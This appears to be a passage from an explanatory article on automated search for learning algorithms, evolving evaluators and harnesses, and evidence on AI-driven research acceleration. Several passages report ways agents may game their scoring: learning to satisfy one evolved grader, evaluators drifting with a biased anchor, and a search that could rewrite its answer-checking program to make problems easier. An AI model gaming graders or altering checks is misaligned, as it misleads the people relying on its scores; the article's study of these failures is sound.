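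The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the human-written papers and 29% to 31% of those from the new system's writing agents. It was 80% accurate on the human-written papers, compared with 88% for the HGM-H reviewer. Part of that gap comes from its strictness, since people had accepted half of the papers in the test set.

Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, but no human expert judged the machine-written ones. Rejection counts as the correct decision for every paper in the pool, whatever its quality. This corrects a reviewer that is too lenient, but it could also train a reviewer to penalise a machine's writing style.

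The writing agents did improve by the standards of automated reviewers. On average, four reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers from the best new agent and 21.8% of those from the baseline agent. One of the reviewers had evolved in the same search as the new agent, but the gain does not depend on it. Excluding that reviewer, the averages are 43.7% and 25.7%. However, all four reviewers use language models and may share weaknesses.

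One agent's advantage at writing mathematical proofs depended on which graders scored it. Three automated graders gave the agent an average of 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by people. When the grader from the agent's own search was excluded, the agent averaged 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08. That grader gave full marks to 60% of the agent's proofs, while the other two gave full marks to 40% and 45%. All three gave full marks to 55% of the human-designed system's proofs. The evolved grader may have recognised valid proofs that the others missed, or the agent may have learned to satisfy that particular grader. The results don't show which, because there were only 20 problems and no human graded these proofs.

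### Changing the tasks instead

The same method can change the tasks without relying on a learned judge for scoring. Iacob and colleagues tested this on the reward-design problem from Hyperagents, where the robot walks during the search but must jump in the final test. In one version, the system added walking tasks with progressively wider obstacles.

The average final score was 0.365 with obstacles and 0.306 without. All five searches with obstacles led to a robot that jumped (a score of about 0.35), as did three of the five without. Harder walking tasks may therefore produce reward functions that work on more tasks, but five searches per version are too few to be sure.

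### What still anchors the system

The reviewers and graders evolve, but the anchor labels stay fixed, as does the code that runs the search, including the rule for choosing a new evaluator. The system therefore still has a fixed standard, one level above the evaluator that judges the agents.

If the labels are wrong in a consistent way, the selection rule favours evaluators that share the error. Suppose a tenth of the papers in an anchor are sound but are labelled "reject" because they are short. A reviewer that judges every paper correctly scores 90%, while one that differs only in rejecting sound short papers scores 100%. The second reviewer is selected even if η is zero. The agents then learn to write longer papers, and the anchor score doesn't reveal the error. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak or biased anchor lets evaluators drift, and that even a good one limits them to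 the distinctions it contains.

An anchor can also be correctly labelled but contain the wrong examples. On DeepSWE, the reviewer's cautious anchor score rose from 0.03 to 0.22 over the first three replacements, yet the reviewers accepted nearly every faulty change that the search produced. The anchor's examples came from other language models, and the faulty ones were mostly close to correct. For papers, the anchor contained only human-written work, which is why the adversarial pool was needed. People could keep an anchor relevant by labelling samples of the agents' latest work at each checkpoint, but this would require human judgments throughout the search and rescoring every evaluator in the comparison on the enlarged anchor.

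## What outer search adds over hand design and simpler search

In the searches described so far, people chose the training environments, wrote the evaluator or labelled the examples it relied on. Some researchers expect people to do less and less of this work until search replaces them as the designers of learning algorithms.

### The argument for replacement

In 2019 Jeff Clune, who also worked on the Avida study of mutation rates, proposed "AI-generating algorithms", which would search for network architectures, learning algorithms and training environments together. Programmers once specified by hand which features a program should look for in an image, such as edges at a certain angle. Networks that learned their own features later did better, and Clune expects learned learning algorithms to outperform hand-designed ones too. He cites biological evolution as evidence that a simple outer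 loop can produce a powerful learner.

David Silver and his DiscoRL colleagues suggest that the reinforcement-learning algorithms needed for advanced AI may soon come from agents' experience. Schmidhuber's 1987 proposal went further by having the search also improve its own methods.

The prediction that search will replace hand design depends on four premises:

1. The space that a search covers contains better learning rules than people have designed.
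2. Scores can find those rules at a bearable cost.
3. The gains carry over to tasks outside the search.
4. Search improves learning rules faster than human researchers do.

The history of image features supports these premises less than it may seem to, because people designed the learning algorithm that found the features. People also designed the transformer, the architecture used in current language models.

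### Who supplies the search space

A search can find only what its space contains, and people usually choose the contents. For example, people supplied the value functions in DiscoRL and in the search by Co-Reyes and colleagues. If a search needs such parts to succeed, someone has to think of them first.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) shows how much the search space can matter. They gave ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, and two much simpler methods $20 of language-model calls for each of nine mathematical problems. On one problem, every method improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. They then reformulated the problem by hand so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, a further gain about 20 times as large as the first.

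Defenders of the first premise can reply that DiscoRL beat hand-designed rules built from similar parts, so its search space did contain a better rule. A search over arbitrary code also has no fixed list of parts, and a language model could propose the reformulation. But in the mathematical problems, the formulation was part of the program that checks the answers, and a search allowed to rewrite that program could also make the problem easier without solving it.

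### How much information scores supply

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that an outer loop can gather enough information to design a complex algorithm. Each score requires running an agent for its whole lifetime and provides little information. Choosing one of N candidates provides at most log₂ N bits, so picking the best of 20,000 independently written programs provides about 14.

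Byrnes estimates that the loss function in the search by Co-Reyes and colleagues contained at most 104 bits. Running the resulting algorithm would also require someone to write thousands of lines of code based on existing knowledge of reinforcement learning. He therefore expects outer loops to be good at choosing settings within a family of algorithms that people designed. He thinks such searches will probably contribute to advanced AI, but he does not expect them to do most of the design work and produce an algorithm that nobody can explain.

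Evolution can exceed the 14-bit limit because its selections build on one another. Co-Reyes and colleagues chose each parent as the best of 25 programs. Each such choice supplies up to 4.6 bits, so 23 perfect selections could in principle determine all 104 bits. Real selections supply much less, partly because of the noise that Hu and Tang measured. For example, if two candidates are equally likely beforehand to be the better one, a comparison that picks correctly 75% of the time supplies only 0.19 bits instead of 1.

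Gideoni and colleagues saw the effect of such noise when they searched for ways to combine several language-model calls to solve competition mathematics. The searches evaluated each design three times. Every search picked designs that did worse on the test problems than a simple majority vote, which takes the model's most common answer over five or ten attempts at the same problem.

Meta-gradients avoid the limit on selection because they provide a derivative for every meta-parameter at each outer step. DiscoRL is also a partial counterexample to Byrnes's prediction, because nobody can work out its method by reading its weights, although people designed much of the structure around them.

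A search can also start with most of the information it needs. If p is the probability that a proposal is good enough, the search has to supply only about

−log₂ p

bits. Random mutations might practically never assemble a certain 200-line program. If a language model writes a program that works as well once in 1,000 attempts, the search needs about 10 bits, however long the program is.

This makes the search feasible, but the other bits come mostly from algorithms and explanations that people published. The second premise still holds in some form, but it supports the conclusion less because the search extends human design. That could change if later language models learn from algorithms that earlier searches discovered.

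### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

Sceptics of general learning rules sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorems. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known version in 1997. Suppose there are finitely many candidates and possible scores, and two search methods, A and B, never test the same candidate twice. For any sequence of scores y₁, …, yₘ,

Σ P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, A) = Σ P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, B)

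where each sum runs over every possible problem f, meaning every way of assigning scores to candidates. Averaged over all these problems, the two methods perform equally well.

If each of three step sizes can either work or fail, there are eight possible problems, and every method finds a working step size within two tests in six of them. If every step size smaller than a working one also works, as on the parabolas in the first section, only four problems remain: none works, only the smallest works, the two smallest work, or all three work. Testing the smallest first then succeeds on the first test in three of these four problems, while testing the largest first does so in only one.

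The theorem implies that no learning rule or outer search is best on every possible problem, so a claim that a rule is general needs an assumption about which tasks it will be used on. But the theorem averages over all problems with equal weight, and in almost all of them the scores follow no pattern. Real tasks share a lot of structure, so a rule can do better on all the tasks people care about and worse only on problems that nobody has. The theorem also applies equally to hand-designed rules, so it gives no reason to prefer them.

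The stronger objection to the third premise is empirical. VeLO failed on networks much larger than those it was trained on, and Disco103 did poorly with small agents. One reply is that people also tune their algorithms on benchmarks, and another is that researchers can rerun the search for a new kind of task. Rerunning it gives up some generality and spreads the compute for each search over fewer uses.

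### Evolution against independent proposals

An evolutionary search selects parents and modifies them, but it also makes hundreds of attempts. When it finds something better, the number of attempts alone might explain the improvement.

Li (2026), in *Dictionaries, Not Darwin*, tested this on equation discovery, where a program must find the formula behind a set of measurements. The main comparison used 25 problems with three random seeds each, for 75 runs. Every method made 100 calls per run to the same language model. One method prompted the model for a new formula each time. Another used the best earlier formulas as parents, and a third prompted the model to combine the best parts of several parents.

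Li also tested programs that assign each arriving item to a bin so as to use few bins. On easy versions of the task, no form of evolution was significantly better than independent proposals. The table gives the results for equations and for the hard packing problems.

| Method | Equations: median error | Equations solved, of 75 | Packing: excess bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent proposals | 0.049 | 16 | 3.91% |
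| Earlier winners as parents | 0.045 | 16 | 3.57% |
| Instructed to combine parents | 0.200 | 11 | 3.20% |
| Population kept outside the prompt | – | – | 3.36% |

On the equations, selecting parents made no clear difference, and combining them made results worse. Whether a run succeeded depended mostly on the quality of its first proposals. When a successful run was paired at random with a failed one, the successful run had the better first proposals about 96% of the time.

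On hard packing problems, keeping a population and recombining its members beat independent proposals in seven of nine comparisons and tied in two. Instructing the model to combine two parents won eight and tied one, with a quarter of the calls. Modifying parents for 20 generations won five and lost three, which could easily be chance. Some parts of evolution can help, but nine comparisons with one language model are limited evidence of which ones.

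Li then replaced the generations with a search that takes the individual terms from 100 independent formulas, adds some standard mathematical terms, and looks for the combination of at most six that best fits the data. This solved 50 of the 75 runs. On the benchmark's full set of 239 problems, it reached the required accuracy on 73.2%, compared with 49.2% for the best earlier method, which used ten times as many calls. The language model's contribution varied. On a second set of 90 runs, the standard terms alone solved 24, while the standard and model terms together solved 23.

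Gideoni and colleagues reached a similar result on their nine mathematical problems. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and a method that showed the model random earlier programs, with no preference for good ones, did so on six. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so the exact counts could change. ShinkaEvolve's results also depended on its prompt. It found the best known way to pack circles in a square in all three runs with expert hints, but in one of three with a plain description.

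*Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026) compares long and short evolutionary runs by dividing 200 proposals among one, two, five or ten runs. On problems where small errors in the data greatly change the answer, all four divisions did about equally well. A single run of 200 generations and ten runs of 20 did best, so longer runs had no clear advantage.

However, *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that the two simple methods of Gideoni and colleagues did worse on its own three test domains, though it also proposes another simple method that was competitive there. None of these comparisons involved learning rules. A similar control for learning rules would have a language model write every candidate from the same prompt, and would give each one the same training runs as the evolved candidates.

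### Evolved harnesses against more attempts

The computation used to search for a better harness could instead go toward more attempts at the tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares these two uses on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Each method could make five attempts per task. The table gives the average success rate of three language models, in percent.

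| Use of the budget | Final answer chosen without tests | At least one of five attempts passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2 | – |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Repeated revision of the answer | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| One harness evolved for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness revised separately for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Revising the answer, or just trying again, did better than evolving a shared harness. But an evolved harness can be reused on new tasks, while each new task needs its own extra attempts. Wang and colleagues therefore also evolved harnesses on 45 tasks, chose among them on 10 more, and tested the result on the remaining 34. The average success rate was 63.2% both before and after evolution. Two test runs per model on 34 tasks may be too few to detect a gain of a few percentage points.

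Long games gave a different result. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out the rules by playing, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it only revised its play and 77.5 when it could also rewrite its harness. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2 with the same change. Part of the gain came from changes to memory, and the rest came from written skills and new tools, such as one the agents wrote to compare successive images of the game.

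These agents changed their harness for each game using feedback from that game, so the result shows that adapting a harness within a task helps, but does not test whether the harness works on other tasks. Larger budgets may also help shared harnesses. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), the scores of two language models rose steadily as the time for harness evolution grew from 24 to 48 hours.

### Do agents change how a model learns?

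A better harness does not change the training algorithm. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents can improve the training algorithms in ten research projects, each with a different kind of method, such as preference optimisation or pruning. An agent had four hours on one graphics processor to rewrite a project's code and try out ideas on a quick test. The researchers then ran the code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model with an evaluator that the agent could not use.

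A score of 0 means the model is no better than an uninformed guess, 0.1 matches the project's original algorithm, and 1 is a perfect result. Across 290 attempts, the average was 0.166, and 124 attempts scored below 0.1. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. The scale makes progress look small because some perfect results are impossible, such as a language model predicting every word of ordinary text.

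A language model then classified the changes in 263 submissions. More than half (141) changed only how the run was carried out, such as its length, its hyperparameters or which saved model to keep. The other 122 changed the loss, the training signal, the update rule or the data, and averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the first group. Stronger systems made these deeper changes more often, so the changes may not account for the whole gap.

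The highest reasoning setting raised the share of submissions that changed how the model learns from 8% to 64%, and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196. Many agents may therefore be able to change the algorithm but not attempt it unless they can reason more. Models newer than the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 versions tested may also attempt it more often.

One task contributed a large part of the gains. Without it, the gap between the two groups shrinks from 0.100 to 0.054. In this task, the original project used reinforcement learning to train a model on puzzles, and the model solved 17% of them. Several coding agents instead generated puzzles, labelled each step with the best move and trained the model to imitate those moves, which raised the success rate to 100%. This was a good solution, but it works only where a program can calculate the best move, so it is not a better reinforcement-learning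 algorithm.

Chi and colleagues also cite a comparison of Karpathy's autoresearch with classical optimisers, in which the agent's edits behaved much like hyperparameter tuning and did worse than CMA-ES.

### Research speed inside the laboratories

The fourth premise concerns speed, and the most direct evidence comes from AI companies. A team from METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

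*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, if the pace doubled, it would have risen only about 20% without AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

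METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) finds that systems can sometimes get better at improving themselves, but that published studies do not yet show reliable acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding, since METR measured a whole company and most of the studies in the survey concern single systems.

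*OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

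### How joint research differs from a closed loop

These figures describe people and agents working together. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. In a closed outer loop, a fixed program and a score determine most of those decisions.

People can also change the question, a step that most outer loops leave out. The reformulated inequality shows how much this can add. Designing a good evaluation takes similar judgement, and METR tested models on this task in a later study by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations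 useful.

Human involvement also limits how much agents can speed up a team's work. Suppose the work consisted entirely of two-to-four-hour tasks, and agents completed 46% of them instantly. People would still need 54% of the original time for the rest, so the team could work at most 1/0.54, or about 1.85, times as fast. Checking the agents' work would lower this figure, but agents can raise it by running useful experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

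A closed loop has no such limit, but nobody is there to intervene when the score stops being informative, as happened when Iacob and colleagues' fixed reviewer accepted every paper.
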